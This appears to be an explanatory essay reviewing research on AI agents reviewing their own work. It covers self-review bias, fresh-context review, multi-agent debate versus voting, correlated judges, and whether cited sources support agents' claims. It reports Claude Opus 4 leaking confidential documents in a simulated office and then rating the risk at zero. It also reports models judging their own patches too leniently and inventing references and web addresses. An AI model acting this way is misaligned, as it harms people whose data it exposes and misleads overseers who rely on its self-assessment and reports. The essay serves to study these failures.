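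Telling the model in a fresh context that it had written the patch made little difference. The bias appeared when the patch was in the conversation as the model's own earlier output, and it was strongest when the model really had just produced it. A developer can easily miss the bias by testing a self-reviewing agent on code from another model, because that test gives the reassuring 0.99 even when the conversational format is the same.

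More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that reasoning models have no blind spot, because the two experiments measure different things. Tsui's models could still change the answer they were writing, while Khullar and colleagues asked models to judge finished work. A model can be good at revising its answer as it writes and still judge the result too generously.

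In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes leaked confidential documents and then rated the risk of doing so at 0 out of 10. When shown the same action in a fresh context, it rated the risk at 9 or 10. Such complete reversals were not typical. The conversations were also short and simple, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is still unknown.

### What accumulates in a long conversation

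Song estimates that an agent's working session often exceeds 50,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models read, while a finished piece and a request to review it take about 5,000. Song discusses several reasons why the longer context could impair the review. One is anchoring, the tendency to give early information too much weight in later judgements. The first draft and the model's reasons for it become the starting point for everything that follows. Another reason is length. Nelson Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that models use the beginning and end of a long text better than the middle, and Kelly Hong and colleagues found in 2025 that 18 models performed worse as their inputs grew.

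Many harnesses shorten a long context by having a model summarize it, and the summary can turn an observation into a decision. In one example from *CompAct-Bench* (2026), an agent was looking for a clinical trial whose report had seven authors and 63 excluded participants. It had found an article with the right number of exclusions but eight authors. Twelve models then summarized the work so far, and all of them recorded the eight authors. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen 3.7 Plus treated the article as ruled out and moved on to other trials. Qwen 3.8 Flash left open the possibility that a citation style had omitted one author. An agent that continues from one of the first three summaries has little reason to go back to the article.

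### Ten rounds of improvement

If reviewing work once helps, reviewing it again might help more. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) ran 144 sequences in which a model was asked ten times to improve or correct its previous answer. The tasks were arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection, and the models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all small and now old. In half of the sequences, the model received one piece of outside information in the third round, such as the result of a calculation or a factual check.

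DeVilling used normalized edit distance to measure how much each answer differed from the previous one. This is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, scaled for length. Without outside information, the change per round fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh. It fell by 84% for Claude 3 Haiku and 37% for Gemini. In the sequences with a check at round three, the change was 28% higher at round four than at round two.

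However, edit distance doesn't measure correctness. Inserting "not" into "the backups do work" is a tiny edit that reverses the meaning, while a complete rewording may leave the same error in place. Edit distance would also fall steeply after the first round if a model fixed its only mistake in that round and then left the answer alone. The outside check gave the model new material, so some rewriting was likely even if the answer didn't improve.

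Accuracy results would settle the matter, but DeVilling reports only that accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly without outside checks. DeVilling gives no figures for this, and reports no accuracy for the sequences with a check. The instructions also forbade the models to add new information except at the checking step, which would make a model less likely to bring in facts from its training that it had not yet used. In a later summary, *Why LLMs can’t self-correct without grounding*, DeVilling claims only that reflection predictably stalls without outside input, not that all reflection is useless. The experiment supports that narrower claim, but only with respect to the wording of the answers.

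### Starting a new session

If the conversation is part of the problem, an easy remedy is to review the work without it. In what Song calls Cross-Context Review, the same model reviews the work in a new session, where it receives only the finished piece and a request to check it.

The conversation already contains the piece, so a model that reads only the piece gets no extra information. Reading less can therefore help only if the model uses the longer text badly. Tran and Kiela allowed for this possibility with their degraded context.

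Song had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of work: ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each piece then had five errors planted in it, for a total of 150: a false fact, an internal contradiction, something that would fail in its intended setting, something that readers would misunderstand, and an important omission. The same model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

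The score, F1, combines precision (the share of the reviewer's findings that match a planted error) with recall (the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds). F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high.

| Reviewer | What it could read | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The finished piece only | 28.6% |
| Self-review, once | The whole working conversation | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The original prompt and the piece | 23.8% |
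| Self-review, twice | The working conversation and the first review | 21.7% |

The fresh reviewer found an average of 1.4 of the five errors planted in each piece and raised 3.1 false alarms. Some of those alarms may have pointed to real errors, because only planted errors counted and the model-written pieces may well contain others.

The first version of the paper reported a score of 24.6% for the single self-review and concluded that a fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song later audited the data and corrected the score to 27.1%. In the revised version, the fresh session's advantages over the single self-review and over the reviewer who saw the prompt depend on one run. Only its advantage over the double self-review is statistically robust across the three runs (p = 0.004 after adjusting for multiple comparisons). The audit also excluded one run of uncertain provenance, and the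 surviving records do not include the model's raw output.

A difference in language complicates even the robust comparison. The pieces and the self-reviews were in Korean, but the fresh sessions answered in English. The model may reason better in English, but the scoring program compared keywords with a Korean-language list of errors, so it may have given the English reviews too little credit. Song concludes that the direction of the distortion is uncertain. The reviewer who saw the prompt also answered in English and scored lower, so English alone does not explain the fresh session's result.

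A new session is probably the better place for a model to review its work. The 1.5-point difference between a fresh session and one ordinary self-review doesn't justify preferring either. The stronger case for a fresh context comes from Khullar and colleagues' results on software patches, where a test suite determined correctness.

### More than one fresh review

Song's follow-up, *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), reused the 30 pieces with Korean prompts throughout and a better scoring program. A single fresh review scored 0.376, up from 0.286. Song attributes the rise to the scoring rather than to better reviewing, which shows how much such figures depend on the matching method.

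Adding a second fresh review and pooling the findings raised recall from 53% to 62% but lowered F1 to 0.263. Letting the reviewer question a separate author session, read the answers and review again gave an F1 of 0.303. In a trial run of that version, one reviewer stopped focusing on the work, and three of its four new findings were complaints about the author's answers.

Song argues that the decline occurs because a reviewer asked to look again, after the easy errors are gone, is under pressure to find something and invents new errors. That could account for the version with questions. It fits the pooled fresh reviews less well, because the second reviewer had no sign of an earlier review. Two such reviews together produced 18.4 findings per piece, almost exactly twice the 9.3 from one review, so the second reviewer apparently behaved just like the first. Pooling kept the false alarms from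 both reviews, and the scoring also penalized every repeated finding. Without that penalty, the average figures would give an F1 of roughly 0.41 for one review and 0.35 for two, still a decline but a smaller one.

Combining the reviews differently reverses the result. When Song took three fresh reviews and kept only the findings that at least two shared, the score was 0.393, slightly above that of a single review. A vote removes false alarms that only one reviewer raises, but it can't remove a mistake that most reviewers share. The better rule also depends on what is being reviewed. The second fresh review found about one additional real error for every ten false alarms it added, which could be worthwhile for medical device software but not for a slide deck.

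### The invented references

Song also tried the method on the paper itself. One session wrote the draft. A second, given the draft but not the conversation that produced it, found 15 errors, including two serious mismatches between numbers in the abstract and the tables. After Song corrected these, a later session asked specifically to verify the references found wrong author names in seven of the 15 entries, three with invented co-authors and four with wrong initials. Three works cited in the text were missing from the reference list.

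A careful reader can find a missing entry, or a mismatch between an abstract and a table, using only the paper. But the reader can't tell an invented co-author from a real one that way, and the first fresh reviewer missed all seven entries.

Song never states whether the later session had a search tool or any other access to publication records, so we cannot conclude from this case that a fresh context alone was enough. If the session had such access, it succeeded because it checked the authors' names against a record. If it did not, it compared the entries with what the model had learned about well-known papers in training, and it recalled the corrections in much the same way as the errors had been produced. In either case, the session had a narrower assignment than the earlier reviewer, which may explain much of the difference.

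Song's two papers both cite a 2025 paper on the "dark side" of self-correction by Qingjie Zhang and nine others. The two reference lists agree on all ten surnames but on only two of the given names. For example, one has Di Wang, Haoting Qian and Han Qiu where the other has Dingjie Wang, Hao Qian and Haipeng Qiu. Comparing the lists shows that at least one is wrong, but someone has to check the cited paper to find out which.

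Software can do this on a large scale. The tool in *Hallucination Detector* (2026) uses a language model only to split a reference into title, authors, venue and year. It then searches Semantic Scholar, an index of more than 200 million papers, for the closest match and scores how well each field agrees. *CiteCheck* (2026) adds a second model to review suspicious cases, such as a genuine link beside the title of a different work. That model receives both the citation and the matched record, so it can compare the names in the two.

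These citation checks also make mistakes. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five such tools and found that they misread references, lacked complete records and gave inconsistent results. A real but obscure report may be missing from every index. Still, the result of a check depends on which papers exist, unlike the result of rereading the reference list.

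People who review only the text have the same difficulty. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), the company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted in 2025. The human reviewers had no part in writing those papers and read them fresh, as a model does in a new session.

Instructions do not supply the missing evidence either. The critic's prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tells the model to judge an answer "purely on the evidence provided", which is only the question and the proposed answer. This is a sensible guard against invented objections. But if the answer rests on a false premise that the question does not expose, a critic can follow the instruction and still approve the answer. Chen and colleagues' theorem about gates that read only text applies to this critic too.

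Removing context can also remove evidence. Suppose the planner in the backup case had tried to restore a file, received a decryption error, and attributed it to a busy server. A reviewer in the same session would read both the error and the planner's explanation, and might accept the explanation. A fresh reviewer given only the final report would see neither the explanation nor the error message, which was the only item in the conversation that depended on the key. It would be better to give the fresh reviewer the report and the raw output of the restore attempt, without the planner's explanation.

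## Separate roles, debate and agreement between models

Role separation assigns the planning, the work, the criticism and the judging to separate agents, or to separate calls of one model. The designer has to decide what each agent passes to the others, for example whether to give a reviewer the report and the raw log without the planner's explanation. Each agent has a shorter context and a narrower job, but the team gets new information about the world only if one of its members can observe it.

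### What the agents pass to one another

| Arrangement | What each agent reads | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator and workers | Each worker reads its assignment and its own tool results; the orchestrator reads the workers' reports | The orchestrator's synthesis |
| Writer and critic | The critic reads the draft; the writer reads the criticism | A revised draft |
| Debate | Every agent reads the question and the others' latest answers | A vote or a summary after the last round |
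| Panel of judges | Every judge reads the same work and none of the other verdicts | A majority verdict or an average score |

Suppose an orchestrator sends one worker to read the backup manual and another to restore a file. Unless the workers attach the manual and the restored file to their reports, the orchestrator has to trust what they report. A critic that sees only the draft is in the same position as a reviewer in a fresh session. Debaters who all have the manual can correct one another's misreadings of it, and a panel can outvote a careless judge, but neither group will find out that the encryption key has changed.

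So it matters, when comparing experiments, whether the agents had tools. In most experiments on debate they had nothing but text.

### Teams that can use tools

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams on tasks that require searching, running programs or acting in a simulated world. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and eight of the nine on two more. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, for a total of 260 configurations in the 2026 revision. The tools and prompts were the same throughout, and single agents got extra turns to compensate for working alone.

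In the simplest team, three agents worked in isolation and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In another, an orchestrator directed three workers for up to five rounds. The remaining two teams used a three-round debate and a hybrid of orchestration and debate. The table shows how the success rates of the isolated agents and the orchestrated team differed from the single agent's.

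| Task | Single agent | Isolated agents | Orchestrator and workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

These are relative changes. In Minecraft, the isolated agents' success rate was 17.0%, which is 70% below 56.8%. The average change across all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3%, so the average is of almost no use for predicting how a team will do on a particular task.

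Individual runs suggest why the extremes are so far apart. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the item. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although the look-up was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. In the financial tasks, one agent in a team searched the news, another read company filings and a third studied operations, while a single agent worked through the same sources in turn and covered less of each. Some of the team's gain on the financial tasks may therefore come from gathering more outside information, though Kim and colleagues did not separate this from the other effects of teamwork.

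In their view, their most robust finding is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The regression supports this less well than they suggest. The interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, which expresses this idea, loses significance once they allow for results on the same benchmark being related (p = 0.105). The single agent's score by itself remains significant (p = 0.004), but its positive coefficient means only that teams tend to do well on tasks where one agent does well. There is better evidence from software repair and command-line work, where the threshold predicted the right result for about 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, though each configuration was tested on only 20 tasks.

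### Seventeen times the errors?

Kim and colleagues also measured what they call error amplification, which is 1.0 for a single agent by definition. It was 17.2 for isolated agents, 7.8 for debate, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for a team with an orchestrator that checks the workers' output.

The researchers estimated these figures from execution traces, the records of what the agents wrote and did along the way, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The figures do not count final answers, so they do not show that isolated agents give 17 times as many wrong ones. When the researchers divided a team's failure rate by the single agent's, they got only about 1.1 to 1.3. That ratio could not have come near 17, because the single agents already failed on 53% of the tasks. The isolated agents failed on 63% and the orchestrated teams on 54%. By itself, the trace measure did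 not significantly predict success in the regression (p = 0.658).

Central checking reduced some kinds of error. With an orchestrator, contradictions occurred at a rate of 9.1%, compared with 12.3% to 18.7% for single agents. The rate at which agents forgot a fact they had already established was 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2%. Numerical errors fell less, to 18.3%, compared with 20.9% to 24.1%. This is roughly what one would expect, because a checker that reads reports can find a contradiction by comparing two of them, but to find a wrong number it has to redo the calculation or go back to the source.

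The comparison with isolated agents also flatters the orchestrator, since the isolated teams lacked something much cheaper. Nobody counted their votes.

### Giving one agent the same budget

A team of five agents that talk for three rounds makes at least 15 calls to a model. If the team beats a single call, the improvement might come from the conversation or from the extra computation.

Tran and Kiela's equal-budget comparison, in which the single agent nearly always came first or tied, also shows that the kind of team matters. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8%, a two-agent debate 38.8% and a chain of workers 37.9%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 42.6% and the debate nearly matched it at 42.0%, but the chain was still at 38.7%.

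In the chain, a planner divides the question into steps, each worker passes its result to the next, and an aggregator writes the answer. Tran and Kiela examined where this went wrong for Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,175 difficult questions. The single agent alone was right on 124 of them, and the chain alone on 72. In 23 of those 124 cases, the correct answer appeared in the chain's reasoning but not in its final answer. But the chain considered about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent, which sometimes helped. In the 72 cases where only the chain was right, the correct answer appeared in its reasoning 42% of the time and in the single agent's 12.5% of the time.

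When the researchers also replaced 70% of the text's tokens with random ones, the chain did better than the single agent, which supports their idea that dividing the work helps when a single agent can no longer use the context well. Adding irrelevant sentences did not produce the same reversal. They tested only text questions, so the results are not evidence against teams whose members gather different observations.

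*PACE* (November 2026) collects 516 team configurations from nine studies and examines the baselines used to judge them. Many studies compared a team with one attempt by one model. A fairer baseline is a vote among several separate attempts, which also uses extra computation but involves no conversation. Among the results that allow both comparisons, teams beat the single attempt in 123 cases, but in 53 of those they did not beat the vote. Against votes or baselines with a matched budget, teams did 4.2 percentage points worse on average, and they did worse on average in each of the eight studies that made such a comparison. In the ninth, which matched budgets only loosely, teams were 2 points ahead.

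This confirmation is less independent than it seems, because the nine studies include those of Kim and colleagues and of Tran and Kiela, and six of the nine set out as sceptical audits. The paper also reports a new experiment, in which five copies of Llama 3.1, a small model with eight billion parameters, debated 250 hard multiple-choice questions for three rounds. They answered 56.7% correctly and used about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote among 16 separate answers used only about 14,000 tokens and got 58.1%, though the difference in accuracy is well within the margin of error.

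In another condition, each debater received messages that the model had written about a different question. Accuracy fell only to 55.0%, so the content of the discussion can't have contributed much.

### When each agent holds part of the evidence

In principle, conversation should be most useful when the agents know different things. *PACE* tests this with a task psychologists call a hidden profile. Five agents have to choose among four candidates. They all see four criteria that favour the wrong candidate, and each also sees two from a further set of six that together favour the right one. No agent can reliably identify the right candidate alone, but their combined information is enough to do so.

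A single call given all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time. Agents that each saw only their own share of the evidence and then voted were correct 7.7% of the time. Debate raised this to 18.2%, still below the 25% expected from guessing.

The agents did not share most of their private evidence, and all of them disclosed every private criterion in only 6% of cases. Exploratory logs also show that the debaters conformed strongly. When all five agents had chosen the wrong candidate, an agent abandoned that choice 4.4% of the time in a real debate and 63% of the time after reading messages about other cases.

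This result comes from one small model on an artificial task, and stronger models may share evidence more readily. But it means a developer can't assume that a restore error seen by one agent will affect the team's conclusion. The agent has to report the error, and the others have to give it more weight than their agreement with each other.

### Why debate need not improve accuracy

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect little benefit from debate itself. It shows that, under certain assumptions, an agent's chance of being right is a martingale, meaning that it can rise or fall at random but its expected next value is always its current value.

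In their model, an agent keeps a weight for each possible answer. Let α₁ be the weight on the correct answer and A the sum of all the weights. The agent answers correctly with probability

p = α₁ / A.

(Formally, the weights define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities.) In each round of debate, the agent reads n answers, its own included, and adds 1 to the weight of an answer for every agent that gave it. If C of the n answers are correct, the new probability is

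p′ = (α₁ + C) / (A + n).

Now suppose that the agents it listens to are, on average, exactly as likely to be right as it is. Then the expected value of C is np. Since α₁ = pA,

E[p′] = (pA + np) / (A + n) = p.

For example, an agent with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one has a 60% chance of being right. If it reads five answers and all five are correct, the weights become 8 and 2, and its chance rises to 80%. If only one is correct, the weights become 4 and 6, and its chance falls to 40%. The probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes is still 60%. The mathematics is the same as in Pólya's urn, in which somebody draws a ball, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats.

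The condition about the other agents holds if all the agents start out alike and each one reads all the others. It can fail if each agent reads only its neighbours in a line or ring, although average accuracy in the researchers' tests stayed nearly constant in that case too.

A vote, by contrast, combines answers without changing any agent's beliefs. In the example, each agent alone is right 60% of the time, and the majority of five independent agents is right 68.3% of the time. If the agents debate for one round before voting, the majority is right only 66.7% of the time, because they have all read the same five answers and so tend to be right or wrong together.

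Choi and colleagues tested five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, on seven benchmarks.

| | All seven benchmarks | Arithmetic | The other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Vote without debate | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.73 |

Most of the vote's lead over debate comes from arithmetic, where debate scored below the single agent. The martingale doesn't predict that drop. With Llama 3.1, the single agent averaged 0.62, debate 0.68 and the vote 0.72, so debate beat the single agent, but voting without debate did better.

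The same paper proves that a vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of independent agents grows, provided each agent is more likely to give the correct answer than any other. On the question about the backups, agents that have only the manual are most likely to give the false answer, so adding more of them would make that answer almost certain to win.

### How debate could do better

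The theorem relies on a model of debate that leaves out arguments. Agents in the model count how many others gave each answer and ignore their reasons, whereas real agents can read the reasons. When an answer is hard to find but easy to check, one agent's argument can overturn a majority. For example, if four agents believe that 391 is prime and the fifth writes 17 × 23 = 391, the four can check the multiplication and change their minds.

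A common proposal is to use agents that differ from one another, so that a weak one may learn from a strong one. The theorem's condition then no longer holds for either agent. But Choi and colleagues also considered the group's pooled belief, which can still be a martingale. Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of being right and the other 40%, and their beliefs carry equal total weight. In expectation, debate brings them closer together, but the weak agent gains only as much as the strong one loses, so their average stays at 60%.

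Teams that combine different roles or models have had varied results. When Choi and colleagues gave the copies of Qwen different professional roles, two rounds of debate scored 84% on medical questions, against 82% for the vote. On school mathematics, debate scored 80% and the vote 94%. Kim and colleagues combined strong and weak models on web research. Their mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points below teams of the stronger model alone, while the mixed debates scored 2 points above.

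Another proposal is to give confident answers more weight. In the example above, suppose agents express more confidence when they are right, so that a correct answer adds 2 to the listener's weights and an incorrect one adds 1. The expected chance of being right then rises from 60% to 68% in a single round. If agents are more confident when they are wrong, and the weights are reversed, it falls to 51%. Weighting by confidence therefore breaks the martingale, but it improves expected accuracy only if agents are more confident when they are right. In the backups example, all the agents would be confident, since the manual is clear.

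Training could also help, by changing how agents respond to disagreement. *PACE* has a simple model for this. In each round, let a be the probability that a wrong agent becomes right and b the probability that a right agent becomes wrong. If a share p of the agents is right, the expected change is

(1 − p)a − pb,

and over many rounds the share approaches a / (a + b). With a = 0.20 and b = 0.05, that limit is 80%. Agents that start at 70% accuracy will improve, and agents that start at 90% will get worse. Training that makes agents quicker to give up wrong answers than right ones raises the limit, but the training has to contain some signal of which answers are right.

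A verifier can supply such a signal during the debate. If it blocks every change from right to wrong, b is zero and the limit is 100%. Choi and colleagues tried an extreme version in which any agent that reached the correct answer kept it from then on. After five rounds, average accuracy was 0.83, well above the vote's 0.77, but this method required the answer key. When they used the majority's answer instead, the two versions they tried scored 0.75 and 0.76, which was better than ordinary debate but no better than the vote.

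### Right answers with fewer reasons

A user may need the reasons as well as the answer. Shin, whose theorem concerns the loss of evidence over successive rounds, also ran experiments on this, in which agents decided whether passages of evidence supported each of 300 scientific claims.

To score how well the evidence supported an explanation, Shin used a language model to split the explanation into separate statements. If a second model judged that one of the passages implied a statement, the statement's score was its similarity to that passage. Otherwise, it scored zero. The explanation's score was the average over all its statements, between 0 and 1.

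Without debate, the score was about 0.35. One debate method kept 88% of the original accuracy, but its score fell by 43%, to about 0.20. Another method's score fell by 39%. When the agents debated and then took a majority vote, the score was 0.006, or 1.7% of the score without debate.

A vote discards the agents' reasons and leaves hardly any statements to score, so the last figure is less alarming than it looks. The other two results are more informative, because those methods did produce explanations and accuracy alone would have shown only a modest decline.

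Shin also tested an arrangement with three roles. One agent writes an explanation, another asks questions about its weak points, and a third answers them by going back to the passages. The procedure then cuts or qualifies the writer's unsupported statements, and this recovered 98% of the original score. A good result was likely, since the procedure removes the kind of statement that lowers the score. The separation of roles is still sensible, because the third agent reads the evidence and not just the other agents' accounts of it. As with any check against supplied documents, the passages themselves could be wrong.

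Human ratings could not settle whether the score measures what it should, because the raters did not agree with one another. Ten people rated 30 items in Korean, and three people rated 200 items in English. Shin found a Fleiss's kappa of at most 0.018, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Two people rated items in both languages, and their ratings differed by 0.8 to 1.4 points between the languages, though the Korean and English items came from different collections.

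Shin concludes that human ratings, as researchers usually collect them, are too unstable to serve as the standard for such scores. That may be right, but it leaves Shin's own score without human confirmation. The experiments are good evidence that debate changes how closely explanations follow the supplied text, as measured by software, but weaker evidence about whether a careful reader would find the explanations worse.

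### How many judges are there really?

Agreement among several judges is weaker evidence if they tend to be wrong about the same things. Error correlation, written ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges are always wrong together.

Suppose that n judges each give a score whose error has variance σ², and that every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

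σ² [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

For independent judges, it would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Survey statisticians use the same formula when they interview several people from one household, who are likely to give similar answers. Ten judges with an error correlation of 0.206 count as

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

independent judges. Three frontier models with a correlation of 0.56 count as

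3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4.

Adding more judges of the same kind soon stops helping.

| Judges on the panel | Effective number at ρ = 0.206 | Effective number at ρ = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| No limit | 4.9 | 1.8 |

With a correlation of 0.56, even an unlimited panel never amounts to two independent judges.

The formula describes how much random error remains in the average. It doesn't account for how accurate the judges are, so three excellent judges may be a better choice than ten poor ones, whatever their effective numbers. It also leaves out any bias that all the judges share. If they all prefer longer answers, the average score will favor longer answers too, no matter how many such judges are used.

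Making agents' errors less alike does not guarantee a more accurate vote. In an exploratory test in *PACE*, mixing Llama with a Qwen model lowered the correlation between the agents' correct answers by 0.175, but the accuracy of the vote rose by only 0.3 points.

Debate can make agreement a less reliable sign of a correct answer, even when the agents start out fairly independent. In the main *PACE* experiment, the five debaters ended up unanimously wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers from the same model. Agents that have debated also agree more often when they are right, so their agreement still has some value. But a user who accepts every unanimous answer would accept nearly seven times as many wrong ones after a debate as without one.

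A panel can also be worse than its best member. On a test of Colombian law, a vote among 15 models scored 0.843, while the best single model scored 0.905. An equal vote gives the weakest model as much influence as the strongest. Using only the best model would avoid this, but identifying it requires comparing the models' answers with answers known to be correct. Agreement among the models isn't enough to identify it, because the most accurate model will sometimes disagree with the other 14.

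## Retrieval: what fetched documents add

An agent that lacks information can get it through retrieval, in which a program fetches documents from a store or the web and places them in the model's context. Developers call this setup retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Unlike a debate or another round of review, retrieval can bring in text that none of the agents had, which raises the limit on what they can learn. How much it raises that limit depends on how the people who wrote the documents came to know what they wrote.

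### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose the agents in the backup example can search all the company's files. The files include a help-desk ticket from June in which an employee complains that a recovered spreadsheet will not open. The ticket is evidence about the encryption key, but it could be lost at any of six steps before it reaches the user.

| Step | What happens | What could go wrong |
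|---|---|---|
| Query | The model writes search terms | It searches for "backup", a word the ticket doesn't contain |
| Ranking | A search program scores each document against the query | The manual, which is all about backups, outranks a three-line complaint |
| Selection | The harness passes on the top few results, often cut into short passages | The passage leaves out the line with the date |
| Reading | The model reads the results along with the rest of its context | It overlooks the ticket among 40 pages of manual |
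| Writing | The model combines what it has read into an answer | It confuses the ticket with an older one and reports that staff fixed the fault |
| Citing | The model attaches a source to each statement | It cites the manual for something that only the ticket contains |

A reader can catch mistakes in the last three steps by comparing the answer with the documents the model received. Mistakes in the first three are harder to notice because the missing evidence never enters the context.

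### Testimony and observation

A fetched page is testimony, so it carries information about the world only if its author observed something or relied on someone who did. What the author observed must also still be true, and the model must report it correctly.

These conditions multiply. Say that an author gets a fact right 95% of the time, that facts of this kind have a 5% chance of changing each month, and that the page is a year old. The chance that nothing has changed is 0.95¹² ≈ 54%. If the model reports pages correctly 90% of the time, and the three chances are independent, they all hold with probability

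0.95 × 0.54 × 0.90 ≈ 46%.

A perfect model would raise this only to 51%. The remaining errors occur because the author was wrong or the information is out of date, and reading more carefully doesn't remove them. The relevant date is when the observation was made, since an article published yesterday may repeat a measurement from 2019.

Retrieval amounts to direct observation when an instrument or program made the record by measuring the thing in question, as with a temperature sensor's log or the output that a restore program saved last night. A query to a live database is an observation of what the database holds at that moment. This is enough to establish how many orders are in the system, but the database's count of boxes in the warehouse is only testimony from whoever entered it.

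Fetching a web page also shows directly what the page contains now. A program can therefore ground its check of a citation by opening the cited page and comparing it with the claim, even if nobody knows whether what the page says is true.

### Do the cited pages support the claims?

Deep research agents search the web over many steps and write long reports with a link beside most statements. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) collected such reports on 130 research questions from agents built on 14 models. They tested whether each cited link opened, and had a language model judge whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim.

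For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and 81% to 96% of the pages were relevant. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini worst. The three open-weight models scored between 24% and 51% and usually failed to produce a cited report. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a page that is relevant to a claim but does not support it. The claim is that a Taylor series, a way of approximating a mathematical function, is a finite sum of terms. The cited textbook covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums.

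Onweller and colleagues misleadingly call their third measure factual accuracy. Their judge marked a claim as unsupported if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left the matter uncertain, so some unsupported claims may be true. A supported claim can also be false if the page is wrong.

The method may understate support. The relevance judge read only the first 5,000 characters of each page, which is less than two printed pages. Onweller and colleagues don't say how much the support judge read. If it had the same limit, any claim drawn from the later part of a long document would count as unsupported. Their software also applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even if the writer didn't mean it to cover them all.

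The judges make mistakes. Leung and colleagues, from the same group at PricewaterhouseCoopers, compared eight models' judgments with human-reviewed labels on 624 pairs of claims and sources, many of which contained planted errors. When judging whether a source supported a claim, the models had F1 scores from 0.65 to 0.75, and models with similar scores differed in how lenient they were. Only 18% of the claims in the test were supported, so the scores do not carry over directly to ordinary reports. Still, the judges' errors are a reason to ignore differences of a few points between models.

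The number of questions is also uncertain. Onweller and colleagues report a success rate of 83.3% for one model, which is impossible with 130 attempts. All 14 success rates are possible with 30 attempts, so each model may have answered only 30 questions.

Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *Deep FinResearch Bench*, where four commercial research agents from 2025 wrote reports on large American companies. The cited sources supported 86% of the claims from OpenAI's agent, 76% from Perplexity's, 70% from Gemini's and 53% from Grok's. All four did worse on numerical claims than on descriptive ones.

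### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls two of the agents could make. The table gives the percentage of claims that the cited pages supported.

| Tool calls allowed | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

The average fall of 42 percentage points combines a 62-point drop with a 22-point drop. Most of GPT-5.4's decline happened in two steps, between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150. Links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout, so a reader who only checked whether the linked pages looked right would not have noticed the decline.

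Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which the model mixes up which page contained what as more pages enter the context. That is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate this cause, because an agent that has searched 150 times may also make more specific claims, which are harder to support. They also give no sample sizes or error margins for the separate depths. The result shows that the citations in the longer reports supported them less well, not that the reports were less true.

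### Addresses that may never have existed

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten models and agents and found that between 5% and 18% did not open. To separate invented addresses from pages that had gone offline, they looked these up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. Between 3% and 13% of all the cited addresses had no archived copy from any date and probably never existed.

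The archive is incomplete, so a real page that it never saved would count as invented. This error makes the figures too high, although Rao and colleagues call them conservative lower bounds for other reasons, such as their exclusion of sites that block automated visitors.

Deep research agents invented web addresses more often than models that search once and answer (10.7% against 4.8%). But the comparison included only two deep research agents, and their rates differed widely (13.3% for Gemini's and 3.5% for OpenAI's). For four of OpenAI's simpler search models, none of the dead addresses had an archived copy, which suggests that the models were making up plausible addresses instead of copying them from search results.

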